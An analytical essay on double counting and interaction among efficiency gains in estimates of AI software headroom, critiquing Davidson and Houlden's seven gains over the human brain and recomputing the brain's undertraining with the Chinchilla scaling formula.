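# Do AI learning-efficiency gains multiply? Double-counting and interaction in estimates of software headroom

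## When efficiency gains multiply and when they do not

Software headroom is the amount by which better algorithms and better data could still improve AI training on fixed hardware. Nobody can measure it directly, so forecasters list the ways machine learning could outdo some reference point, estimate the gain from each and multiply the estimates.

The best-known list of efficiency gains is in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, Forethought, 2025). It names seven gains over the human brain, including longer training, better data and freedom from biological limits. The low estimates for these gains multiply to 10,000 and the high estimates to 10^14. Davidson and Houlden found the high figure extreme and saw "some risk of double counting", so they lowered it to 10^10. They gave no calculation for this 10,000-fold cut, which is as large as their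 entire low estimate. A better-founded correction would require knowing when such gains multiply.

### Training compute, multipliers and headroom

Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Davidson and Houlden put a human lifetime of learning at about 10^24 FLOP, based on 10^15 operations a second for 30 years. They call the first AI that can fully automate AI research ASARA, and their toy assumption is that its training uses 10^28 FLOP, four orders of magnitude (OOMs) more than the human lifetime. An OOM is a factor of ten, so 10^14 is 14 OOMs, and when factors multiply, their OOMs add.

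The efficiency multiplier of a single improvement is how many times less training compute the new method needs to match the old method's performance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) calls this the compute-equivalent gain. It is estimated by comparing the performance of two models trained with the same compute C, one with the improvement and one without. The multiplier is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated compute the old method would need to match the better result.

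The estimated gain from a technique depends on the test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning a model on examples of people following instructions gave a multiplier above 3,900 on tests of instruction-following, one above 130 on some other language tests, and no gain on many others.

An essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains effective compute, which is the multiplier times the compute a developer actually uses. A laboratory that uses 10^25 FLOP and has a tenfold multiplier can train a model as good as the old method would produce with 10^26 FLOP.

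Forecasters want a headroom figure because headroom limits how far a feedback loop can go. In Davidson and Houlden's model, better AI does more AI research, which improves AI further, while hardware stays fixed. The returns to research fall by a constant amount with every doubling of software efficiency and reach zero at the "effective limits", the point beyond which software for that hardware cannot usefully improve. In the model, those limits are 6 to 16 OOMs beyond ASARA. Matching the brain's efficiency accounts for 2 to 6 of those OOMs, and the list of gains over the brain accounts for the other 4 to 10. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so each OOM is about a year of progress at that pace.

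The forecast is sensitive to the top of that range. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson reran the model with a ceiling of 16 OOMs above the brain instead of 10. The chance of more than three years' progress within one year barely changed, but the chance of more than ten years' progress rose by about 10%, from a baseline of about 15%.

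For comparison, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 from 2019 to 2026. This efficiency gain is a little under 3 OOMs. In their rough calibration, the feedback loop is too weak for now to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

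### The condition for multiplying

Suppose improvement A alone multiplies learning efficiency by 2, and improvement B alone multiplies it by 3. Together they multiply it by 6 only if B still triples efficiency when A is already in place. Both figures must also hold at the same scale of training and be relative to the same baseline.

Successive gains always multiply if each is measured against a system that already includes the previous ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the multiplier as a function of compute, where f(C) is the gain for which the new method, using C/f(C), matches the old method using C. Let f be the gain from adding A to the old system, and let g be the further gain from adding B to a system that already has A. The combined gain is then exactly f(C) × g(C/f(C)), with no assumptions about the two methods. But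 a forecaster with a list of separate gains does not know g and uses B's gain over the original system instead, a substitution that requires the condition.

Efficiency gains from real methods do not always multiply, although work on AI progress conventionally assumes that 2x and 3x make 6x. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of Adam, a widely used rule for adjusting a network's weights during training. Adam reduces the compute needed to train transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. But most of the best LSTMs, the recurrent networks that came before transformers, used other rules. Adam therefore has no single multiplier that applies across systems.

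The choice of baseline also affects whether gains can be multiplied. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the network processes any given word. The series' efficiency multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer. Multiplying a factor from the LSTM comparison by one from the transformer comparison therefore gives a product that doesn't measure the gain over any single baseline.

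The condition can fail when gains share a budget. The compute of a training run is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable weights in the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). With compute fixed, ten times the data therefore means a tenth of the parameters. Under the loss formula that Gundlach and colleagues take from the 2022 "Chinchilla" study of scaling, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, has an excess loss (prediction error above the unavoidable minimum) of 0.81. Using ten times the data and a tenth of the parameters lowers this to 0.70. A list of efficiency gains might count this change twice, as "train on more data" and as "stop wasting compute on an oversized model". But the developer would have to repeat the change to get the gain again, and repeating it raises the excess loss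 to 0.95, which is worse than at the start.

Overlap is a fault in the list of gains, where two entries partly describe the same gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues sort their techniques into five categories and warn that some of them overlap. "Scaffolding" programs, which organise a model's work on a problem, commonly generate several candidate answers, but generating and choosing among candidates is also a separate category. If a scaffold gives a 6x gain, of which 2x comes from picking the best of several answers, then a list with "scaffolding, 6x" and "choosing among answers, 2x" multiplies to 12x, while a developer who builds everything on the list gets 6x.

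Even distinct gains can't simply be multiplied if their size depends on scale. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical algorithm worth 2x at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000x at 10^25. The same essay cites work in which filtering training data helps less as scale grows, until with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If a filter is worth 2x in small runs and gives no gain in large ones, and an architecture is worth 2x in small runs and 100x in large ones, the product of their best figures is 200x. But their combined gain is at most 4x in a small run and 100x in a large one, unless each makes the other more effective.

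### Two improvements, measured two ways

Improvements are substitutes if their combined gain is less than the product of their separate gains, and complements if it is more. Whether improvements appear to be substitutes or complements depends on how the separate gains were measured.

A researcher can measure an improvement by adding it alone to the old system (one-at-a-time measurement) or by removing it alone from the new system and recording how much efficiency is lost (leave-one-out measurement). In an example where A alone gives 2x, B alone gives 3x and the two together give 4x, removing B from the complete system leaves 2x, so B appears to be worth 4/2 = 2x. Removing A leaves 3x, so A appears to be worth 4/3, or about 1.3x.

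| A and B together | A and B, one at a time | Product | A and B, leave-one-out | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x (substitutes) | 2 and 3 | 6 | 1.3 and 2 | 2.7 |
| 6x (independent) | 2 and 3 | 6 | 2 and 3 | 6 |
| 9x (complements) | 2 and 3 | 6 | 3 and 4.5 | 13.5 |

For substitutes, the one-at-a-time product is too high and the leave-one-out product is too low. For complements, the reverse is true. If two improvements have separate gains a and b and a joint gain J, the one-at-a-time product is ab and the leave-one-out product is J²/(ab). The geometric mean of these products is J, so the joint gain is exactly halfway between them in orders of magnitude. This doesn't hold in general for three or more improvements, because the leave-one-out product then also depends on the gains from partial combinations.

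So when the product of the individual gains exceeds the measured total gain, that alone does not show that the improvements interfere with each other. Gundlach and colleagues found such an excess when they removed components from a modern language model, and how to interpret it depends on which system they started from.

Efficiency gains can be complements without any unusual mechanism. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training run that needs two processes, each using 50 of its 100 units of compute. Cutting the compute for one process tenfold reduces the total to 55 units, a gain of only 1.8x. Cutting both tenfold reduces it to 10 units, a gain of 10x. The one-at-a-time product is 3.3x and the leave-one-out product is about 30x, so neither is close to the true gain. Multiplying the two processes' own tenfold gains is also wrong, since it gives 100x. If only one process improves, the overall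 gain can never exceed 2x.

Substitutes are just as common. Two data filters that catch mostly the same bad documents will each look valuable alone, but adding the second after the first will remove little more. Overlapping entries in a forecast produce the same test result. The forecaster can fix that overlap by redefining the entries, but the filters will still be substitutes however the entries are defined.

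Davidson and Houlden did not measure any of their seven gains. Each is, in effect, a guess at how much better learning would be if one thing about the brain or its education changed and everything else stayed the same. The product of the seven is too high if the gains overlap or are mostly substitutes, and too low if they are mostly complements. If it is too low, a blanket reduction for double counting makes the estimate worse.

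### Overlap and correlated uncertainty

Forecasters can also be wrong about several factors for the same reason. Someone who underestimates how well the brain learns will probably overestimate several of the gains over it. This correlated uncertainty is easy to confuse with overlap, because in both cases the factors are "not independent", but it affects an estimate differently.

Take two factors, each somewhere between 3x and 30x, or 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs with a centre of 1. Their combined centre is 2 OOMs, or 100x. If the errors are independent, an overestimate of one factor will often meet an underestimate of the other, and the combined range is roughly 1.3 to 2.7 OOMs. If a single unknown drives both, the highs come together and so do the lows, and the range widens to between 1 and 3 OOMs. The centre stays at 2. (The centre here is the median. The ordinary average of the product does rise with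 correlation, because a few enormous values pull it up.)

Suppose instead that both factors include the same half-OOM gain. The central estimate should then drop to 1.5 OOMs, about 30x, even if the forecaster knows each factor precisely. Forecasters should therefore lower the centre to correct for overlap, but account for correlation by widening the range at both ends without lowering the centre.

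### Upward and downward gains

A better method can give more capability from the same compute (an upward gain) or the same capability from less compute (a downward gain). The four-step recipe for the multiplier yields an upward gain, since it fixes the new method's compute at C and finds how much compute the old method would need to match its performance. The factor of 700 from Cunningham and colleagues is a downward gain, since it measures the fall in compute needed to reach GPT-2's performance.

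Epoch AI compares upward and downward gains on a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute. If the new method's line is parallel to the old one, the horizontal distance between them is the same everywhere, so the upward and downward gains are equal. If the new line is steeper, the distance grows with compute, so a gain measured at a level of capability that models passed long ago understates the gain at the frontier.

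Statistical estimates often settle by assumption whether efficiency gains multiply. One regression in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets a model's capability equal to k log F + b(Y − Y₀), where F is training compute, Y is the release date and Y₀ is the earliest release date in the data. The coefficient b, estimated at 0.37 a year, is the yearly rise in capability at fixed compute. Dividing b by k and taking the exponential gives the compute saving at fixed capability, about 20x a year with a 95% interval of 7x to 40x. Because the equation holds k constant over time, the capability gain and the compute saving are the same quantity in different units.

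Davidson and Houlden mean their OOMs as upward gains. They think the limits on downward gains could be much closer, because the training budget can shrink only so far before training becomes impossible. For example, nobody could train a human-level AI with the compute that GPT-4 uses for a single pass through its network.

The historical record, however, consists mostly of downward gains. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. It gives an overall guess of 20x for the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. Davidson and Houlden had cited the record as a reason to doubt their own high figure, because Epoch AI's data showed only about 2 OOMs of gain at GPT-2's level over three years. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that this was downward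 progress, and Davidson agreed that this weakened the argument against a large upper bound. He knew of no data on upward gains, but suggested testing for them by training the best model possible today with GPT-2's compute and working out how much compute the methods of 2019 would have needed to match it.

Some techniques produce one kind of gain and almost none of the other. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger BERT model with 3% of its training compute, a downward gain of more than thirtyfold. But distillation requires a stronger model, so it does not let a developer surpass the best model already trained. A forecaster who multiplies that thirtyfold gain into an estimate of upward headroom overstates the headroom by an OOM and a half.

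## Davidson and Houlden's seven gains over the brain

Davidson and Houlden reach their total of 6 to 16 OOMs in two stages. They first compare two amounts of compute to estimate how much less efficiently ASARA learns than a human does. They then multiply seven separate gains to estimate how much more efficiently than a human the best possible software could learn. Double counting could occur in this second stage.

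### From ASARA to the brain

ASARA's training uses 10^28 FLOP, which is 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more than the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime. The ASARA figure is a tenth of what Epoch AI thinks the largest lab could use by the end of the decade.

The division is meaningful only if the two learners end up equally capable for the compute they use. Davidson and Houlden therefore assume that a FLOP spent running ASARA does as much for AI research as a FLOP in a human expert's brain. This fits their definition of ASARA, in which 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, replace each human researcher, giving 900 times the labour. Suppose a company with 1,000 human researchers uses 10^21 FLOP a second to train ASARA and then the same amount to run it. At 10^15 FLOP a second per brain, it could run the equivalent of a million researchers, or 1,000 for each human researcher, which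 is close to the required 900.

This shows that the assumptions agree with one another, but none of them is a measurement. Davidson and Houlden widen their estimate of the gap to a range of 2 to 6 OOMs because both ASARA's training compute and the brain's computing power are uncertain.

The headroom also depends on where the count starts, even when the limits stay the same. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) starts from GPT-6 and assumes that training it takes 10^29 FLOP, a figure extrapolated from the growth between GPT-2 and GPT-4. That puts the gap to the brain at 5 OOMs. In one variant of their model, Davidson and Houlden start from AI less advanced than ASARA, and so add 3 OOMs to the total distance, making it 9 to 19 OOMs.

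Adding the two stages is safe because the second begins exactly where the first ends. Today's AI already has some of the listed advantages over the brain, but this doesn't make the sum wrong, because both stages use the brain as their reference point. But the second stage assumes that software could keep whatever makes the brain efficient while adding all seven gains. Davidson and Houlden mention one reason to doubt this, which is that evolution developed the brain's hardware and software together. A software intelligence explosion would have to use existing chips, which have their own constraints, such as the speed of memory access.

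### From the brain to the limits

The first three gains in the list improve the data that a brain learns from, and the other four improve how it learns.

| Gain over the brain | Estimate | OOMs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough training data | 10–100,000x | 1–5 | Scaling laws for language models, applied to the brain |
| More relevant data | 3–10x | 0.5–1 | Hours a day that an expert spends on focussed learning |
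| Higher-quality data | 3–300x | 0.5–2.5 | Judgement |
| Freedom from physical constraints | 3–100x | 0.5–2 | Judgement |
| Variation between humans | 3–10x | 0.5–1 | Rough conversion of IQ points into compute |
| Fundamental improvements to the algorithm | 3–30x | 0.5–1.5 | Judgement |
| Coordination | 3–10x | 0.5–1 | Judgement |
| All seven | 10^4–10^14 | 4–14 | |

The totals treat a factor of 3 as half an OOM. With exact factors, the low estimates multiply to 7,290 and the high ones to 9 × 10^13, so the rounding makes little difference.

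Three of the entries have some arithmetic behind them. The largest rests on the claim that a brain has far more connections than a lifetime of experience can train well. The estimate for relevant data assumes that a machine learning expert spends at most 8 hours a day on focussed learning for the job, while an AI could spend 24, which gives the factor of 3. The factor of 10 would require the expert to spend only about two and a half hours a day. Davidson and Houlden think the true figure could be well below 8 hours, given the time people spend on subjects such as poetry and history. The 10^24 FLOP covers every second of the 30 years, so this accounting treats the brain's compute as wasted whenever the expert is asleep or thinking about something else.

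The estimate for human variation is rougher. Davidson and Houlden suppose that combining all the best human mutations, and then making more changes of the same kind, could raise intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. They estimate that doubling the compute of a human lifetime's learning adds about 30 points. A gain of 100 points is then equivalent to a little over three doublings, or 10x the compute.

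Davidson and Houlden give reasons for the remaining four ranges but no calculations. On data quality, people learn much faster from an outstanding communicator who has prepared the material carefully, and AI could prepare even better material, including demonstrations of superhuman performance. The brain also has physical constraints: signals take time to cross it, each connection adjusts using only nearby information, and it cannot reuse the same weights in different places, as transformers can.

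Davidson and Houlden argue that fundamental improvements are possible because evolution searches blindly and often settles for poor designs. Their example is a nerve in the giraffe that runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it began. The genome also limits the brain's learning algorithm to about 10^9 bits, whereas AI could write far more complicated algorithms, or build knowledge directly into a program so that the program doesn't have to learn it. They also list coordination because humans have to work together through language, while copies of an AI could exchange their internal states directly.

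The three entries with arithmetic contribute 2 of the 4 OOMs at the low end and 7 of the 14 at the high end. The other half of each total is based on judgement.

The data gains make up 8.5 of the 14 OOMs. They count as software because Davidson and Houlden define software as every source of AI progress other than compute. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that much recent progress came from using up existing data, such as the internet and most books, and that more AI researchers could not find another supply like it. Davidson agreed that the treatment of data was one of the model's biggest weaknesses. AI systems would have to produce data themselves, for example by building virtual environments or recording their own work on tasks. He thought this could even be an advantage, since internet text is a poor way to teach many real-world skills. But Davidson and Houlden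 acknowledge that producing good data may take a lot of compute, and the three ranges include no deduction for that compute.

### How the upper limit came to be 10 OOMs

The upper limit is only loosely connected to the list. The paper originally gave 4 to 12 OOMs as the product of the seven gains, but Davidson and Houlden lowered the 12 to 10 because it seemed too high and risked double counting.

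A reader added up the high estimates and got 5 + 1 + 2.5 + 2 + 1 + 1.5 + 1 = 14. The reader was apparently Lukas Finnveden, since Davidson mentions elsewhere in the discussion a comment by Finnveden arguing for a wider range. Davidson corrected the 12 to 14 but said he would leave the main results at 10 "for now", and the paper still uses 10. Forethought's note on physical limits, which counts from GPT-6, also uses the range of 4 to 10, for a total of 9 to 15 OOMs.

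| Version | Range before the cut | Range used | Size of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, as first published | 4–12 OOMs | 4–10 OOMs | 100x |
| Paper, as corrected | 4–14 OOMs | 4–10 OOMs | 10,000x |

The discount therefore grew from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10,000, although nobody had found any more overlap. If Davidson and Houlden had estimated the overlap at 2 OOMs and subtracted it, the correction would have raised their upper limit to 12 OOMs. The limit stayed at 10, which suggests that they were judging the total directly. That is a fine way to do it, but then the size of the cut is no evidence of how much the seven entries overlap.

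Davidson and Houlden left the low end at 4 OOMs throughout. The risk of double counting is a reason to lower it, although their sense that the high end was implausible is not. If two entries describe the same gain, multiplying them counts it twice, whether the gain is 3x or 30x. Six of the seven low estimates are 3x, so removing each duplicate among them would lower the low end by half an OOM. Shrinking the low end in the same proportion as the high end would reduce it to 2.9 OOMs, and subtracting the full 4 OOMs would leave no headroom beyond the brain.

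Leaving the low end alone is partly defensible. Davidson and Houlden say "at least" when they give the low estimates for relevant data and data quality, so these two estimates may be cautious enough to allow for some overlap. Davidson and Houlden do not make this argument, and it would not apply to the other entries.

### Where the ranges came from

Another reader asked why fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm should be worth 3x to 30x rather than 300x or 3,000,000x. Known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. The reader also asked what ruled out a gain of 3,000x or 3,000,000x from better data, and saw no argument in the paper for a total of 4 to 10 OOMs. More broadly, the reader complained that 40 pages of modelling made the forecast look much better supported than its inputs were.

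Davidson defended the modelling, which he described as four lines of code, but conceded weaknesses in the inputs. He called the entry for fundamental improvements, which stands for all other possible improvements, "especially ungrounded". He added it after a reviewer pointed out that such improvements might exist, because leaving them out would have biased the estimate downwards. To make the list, he interviewed people about how learning could become more efficient than in the brain, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and had others review the results. He accepted that the real uncertainty might be far wider than the model's range, but thought a week of research and expert interviews could improve the estimate substantially.

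An entry for "all other improvements" involves no double counting with the other six entries if the people guessing its size first exclude everything those entries cover. The guesses would also have to be of successive gains, but Davidson does not describe asking for them in that form.

The reader went on to say that the paper had no evidence, even informal, about the limits that determine the size of an intelligence explosion. Davidson disagreed and listed five kinds:

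- The returns to software research may already be too low for progress to accelerate, in which case the explosion would be short.
- Ten OOMs is more than the total efficiency gain in many technologies, and comparable to the gain in computing hardware.
- The paper estimates the gap between ASARA and human learning, which could have turned out much larger or smaller.
- Readers can see roughly where the numbers for undertraining, relevant data and human variation come from.
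- The interviews could have turned up no big improvements on the brain, but they turned up several.

These are reasonable grounds for a view about the size of an intelligence explosion, which is what the reader had asked about, but most of them provide little evidence about the seven ranges. Low returns to research would stop progress before it reached the limits, wherever those were. The gap between ASARA and human learning belongs to the other stage of the estimate, and the comparison with past technology concerns the total. That leaves the three calculations and the interviews as evidence for the ranges. Davidson granted that the paper would do little to change the mind of someone who already believed one of the gains was enormous.

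The exchange changed the paper. Davidson removed the word "exactly" from its description of how big the explosion would be, and Davidson and Houlden now describe the distance to the limits as involving "a fair amount of guesswork". They also added that the gains from escaping physical constraints and from fundamental improvements could plausibly exceed their upper estimates. The paper now gives a reason to lower the high end (overlap) and a reason to raise it (some ranges may be too narrow), but doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

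### Whether 14 OOMs is too high

Davidson and Houlden's other reason for the cut is that the high end is implausible, but that judgment depends on the comparison. They compare it with past gains in AI training, citing Epoch AI's figure of 2 OOMs in three years at GPT-2's level. That figure is a downward gain, and it is better evidence of pace than of limits. At 2 OOMs every three years, a 10-OOM improvement in software would take 15 years and a 14-OOM improvement 21 years. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so nobody could yet have observed a gain of either size at that pace.

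Finnveden was not convinced that 14 OOMs was extreme. The estimate concerns the limits of what arbitrarily powerful technology could do, and there are few reference points for that. One example of progress on this scale is the cost of a transistor, which fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Finnveden admitted the example was somewhat cherry-picked.

Davidson thought it was a good example, but pointed out that it began with a technology much worse than anything evolution had produced. The seven gains begin with the brain, which is much harder to improve on. He suggested looking at energy efficiency, where we can estimate how far the brain is from a physical limit.

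The brain does about 10^15 FLOP a second on 20 watts, or 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, which is slightly better than today's chips. Forethought derives an upper limit on this efficiency from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. One joule can erase at most 3 × 10^20 bits. An operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and outputs one must erase at least 8 bits, and intermediate steps raise this to about 10. The maximum is therefore about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, nearly 6 OOMs better than the brain. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed this limit.

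Davidson noted that 6 and 14 OOMs are only about a factor of two apart on a logarithmic scale. He came to think that 16 OOMs, which allows for some of his high estimates being too low, was a reasonable upper limit, though it still seemed too high to him.

The energy calculation makes it easier to believe that evolution left several OOMs of improvement unused. We can't use it to choose between 10 and 14, because Landauer's principle limits the number of operations per joule, while the seven gains concern how much a system learns from each operation.

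## The undertrained brain: model size and training data as one gain

The largest of the seven gains, 10x to 100,000x, comes from giving the learner enough data. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections whose strengths change as it learns, but gets only about 10^9 data points in a lifetime, at one a second for 30 years. Language models use compute most efficiently when trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. If a synapse is like a parameter and a data point is like a token, the brain gets one token for every 100,000 parameters. They call the brain severely "undertrained" and suggest this is because no organism lives long enough to learn for thousands of years.

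The estimate of the gain comes from placing the brain on a scaling law for language models. Repeating the calculation shows where the gain comes from and how much of it depends on the count of data points.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

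L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from a limited number of training tokens. The excess loss is the sum of these two terms. A and B set how large the terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

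Since training compute is C = 6ND, raising N by 1% on a fixed budget means cutting D by 1%. The larger N lowers the size term by about α% of its value, and the smaller D raises the data term by about β% of its value. At the best split the two changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is then β/(α+β), or 45%, of the excess loss, and the data term is the other 55%. Combining this condition with ND = C/6 gives the optimal model for any budget:

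N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

With the published constants, G is 1.34 and the exponents are 0.45 and 0.55, so parameters and data should grow at nearly the same rate. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the excess loss by about 30%.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the advice by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. According to the formula, a model with the optimal balance of size and data could have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of the compute.

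### The calculation for the brain

Putting N = 10^14 and D = 10^9 into the formula gives a training cost of 6 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the 10^24 that Davidson and Houlden use for a human lifetime. The data term accounts for 1.240 of the 1.247 excess loss and the size term for 0.007, so nearly all the excess loss comes from a lack of data.

An optimal model with the same excess loss has a size term of 0.563 and a data term of 0.684. Solving these terms gives 255 million parameters and 8.4 × 10^9 data points. Training it takes 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, which reduces compute by a factor of about 47,000, or 4.7 OOMs.

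In the paper's appendix, Davidson and Houlden first read a gain of over 5 OOMs off a graph, then cite code by Tamay Besiroglu that gave 4.5. The difference between 4.5 and 4.7 is probably due to rounding. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reports more precise versions of the original constants, found in the 2022 paper's source files. These include a β of 0.2849 instead of 0.28, and they give a gain of 4.5 OOMs.

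Besiroglu and colleagues also found a problem with the original constants besides rounding. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over data points instead of summing them, which made their fitting program stop too early. The resulting formula gave about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team's other two methods supported about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from a graph and refitted the formula, which then gave about 20. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) provides another set of constants, fitted to a different collection of web text.

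| Constants | Brain's excess loss | Optimal parameters | Optimal data points | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 1.25 | 255 million | 8.4 billion | 4.7 OOMs |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.13 | 348 million | 8.3 billion | 4.5 OOMs |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.07 | 291 million | 7.0 billion | 4.7 OOMs |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.00 | 358 million | 7.0 billion | 4.6 OOMs |

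Although the choice of constants hardly matters, all four sets rest on experiments from the same 2022 study, and the brain is far outside the range of those experiments. It has about 6,000 times as many synapses as the largest model had parameters, and a fifth as many data points as the smallest training run had tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five training runs with unusually little data for their size because the formula fitted them badly. The runs with the least data had just under 0.4 tokens per parameter, while the brain has 0.00001 data points per synapse.

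More recent work also gives reason to distrust long extrapolations. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to the smaller runs in the original data and tested it on larger ones. The formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew to 50x. *Skaling* (2026) drops the assumption that limited data adds the same amount to the loss of every model, regardless of size. In most of its tests, it predicts losses outside the fitted range better than the Chinchilla formula does.

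The estimate also depends on the number of synapses. The usual figure of 10^14 corresponds to about 10^11 neurons with around 1,000 synapses each, the average given in AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain*. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (Beren, 2022) gives a lower figure, equivalent to 10 to 30 trillion parameters, partly because most neurons are in the cerebellum and have very few synapses. With 10^13 parameters the gain falls to 3.7 OOMs, and with 10^15 it rises to 5.7. Each tenfold increase in synapses adds one OOM because, under the formula, the extra synapses increase compute proportionally but add almost no performance.

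### Why a bigger model is not a separate gain

The optimal model has 390,000 times fewer parameters than the brain and 8.4 times as much data, and dividing the first factor by the second gives the 47,000x saving. Shrinking the brain to 255 million parameters without adding data raises its excess loss from 1.25 to 1.80. Adding the data without shrinking the brain lowers the loss but raises the compute to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Because the saving requires both changes, they are a single gain, as in the earlier example of a fixed training budget.

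A bigger model would have almost no advantage over the brain if it were trained on the same amount of data. Beren notes that the brain's size is limited by its energy use, and perhaps by cooling and the need for a baby's head to fit through the birth canal. A data centre has none of these limits. But at 10^9 data points, even a model with infinitely many parameters would have an excess loss of 1.240, compared with the brain's 1.247. An optimal model would need only 4% more compute to make the same improvement, so a "bigger model" factor of 3x or 10x would be almost entirely imaginary.

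A bigger model helps once there is enough data for it, but the undertraining gain already includes that benefit. At a fixed compute budget, the optimal split between model size and training data determines how large the model should be. A model larger than that performs worse at the same budget, and raising the budget adds compute, which is excluded from software headroom.

The floor of 1.240 applies to a particular way of training, and a better method could reach a lower loss with the same 10^9 data points. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies how to train a language model when data is fixed and compute is unlimited. With ordinary methods, adding parameters eventually makes the model overfit, meaning that it learns accidental patterns in its training data. But with weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small) at 30 times the usual strength, the loss kept falling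 as the model grew. Training several models independently and combining their predictions further lowered the limit that the loss approaches.

That would be an improvement in the learning algorithm, and it would probably substitute for the undertraining gain. Strong weight decay and combined models are valuable because data is scarce, whereas the undertraining gain assumes new data is available. These techniques would therefore help a developer with plenty of data less than they do when measured on their own.

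### The same gain measured upward

The 4.7 OOMs are a downward gain, but the list is meant to contain upward gains. The upward version measures how good a model the brain's budget could produce.

At 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the optimal model has 33 billion parameters, is trained on 3 trillion data points and has an excess loss of 0.24. The constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give a larger model, with 74 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion data points. These figures almost exactly match Chinchilla, which Hoffmann's team trained with nearly the same compute. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* gives 70 billion parameters and 1.37 trillion tokens for Gopher's slightly smaller compute budget.

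To express this improvement as a multiplier, we need to know how much compute the old method would take to reach a loss of 0.24. The answer depends on what we count as the old method:

| What can change in the baseline | Compute needed for an excess loss of 0.24 | Upward gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number of synapses | No amount is enough | Undefined |
| Only the length of the lifetime | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.6 OOMs |
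| Both, in the brain's present ratio | 7.9 × 10^28 FLOP | 5.1 OOMs |

If the baseline is a brain limited to 10^9 data points, the excess loss never falls below 1.240, so the multiplier is undefined. A brain of the present size could reach an excess loss of 0.24 by living about 12,000 years, which would take 400 times as much data and compute. If brains grew in proportion to their lifetimes, most of the extra compute would go to synapses that contributed nothing, and the apparent gain would be much larger.

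The 4.7 figure still works as an upward gain if capability is measured by how much compute an optimal learner would need to match it. On that scale the brain corresponds to 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP and the rebalanced model to 6 × 10^23, so the upward and downward gains are equal. This suits a forecast expressed in effective compute. But the other six factors must then also be gains over a learner with the optimal split, because the brain is no longer part of the comparison.

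The rebalanced model also needs 3,000 times the brain's data, or 3 × 10^12 data points. At one point a second, processing them all would take nearly 100,000 years. The calculation assumes that the last point is as informative as the first, an assumption that also matters for the gains from data quality.

### How many data points a lifetime contains

A rate of one data point a second is a convention. The constant B in the Chinchilla formula was fitted to tokens of text, so D should be the number of tokens that would teach a language model as much as a lifetime teaches a brain. A LessWrong comment, *Chinchilla scaling already suggests the human brain is too big*, argues that we could just as easily divide experience into twice or half as many snapshots. It also expresses doubt that anyone could convert neurons and lifetimes to N and D to within an order of magnitude.

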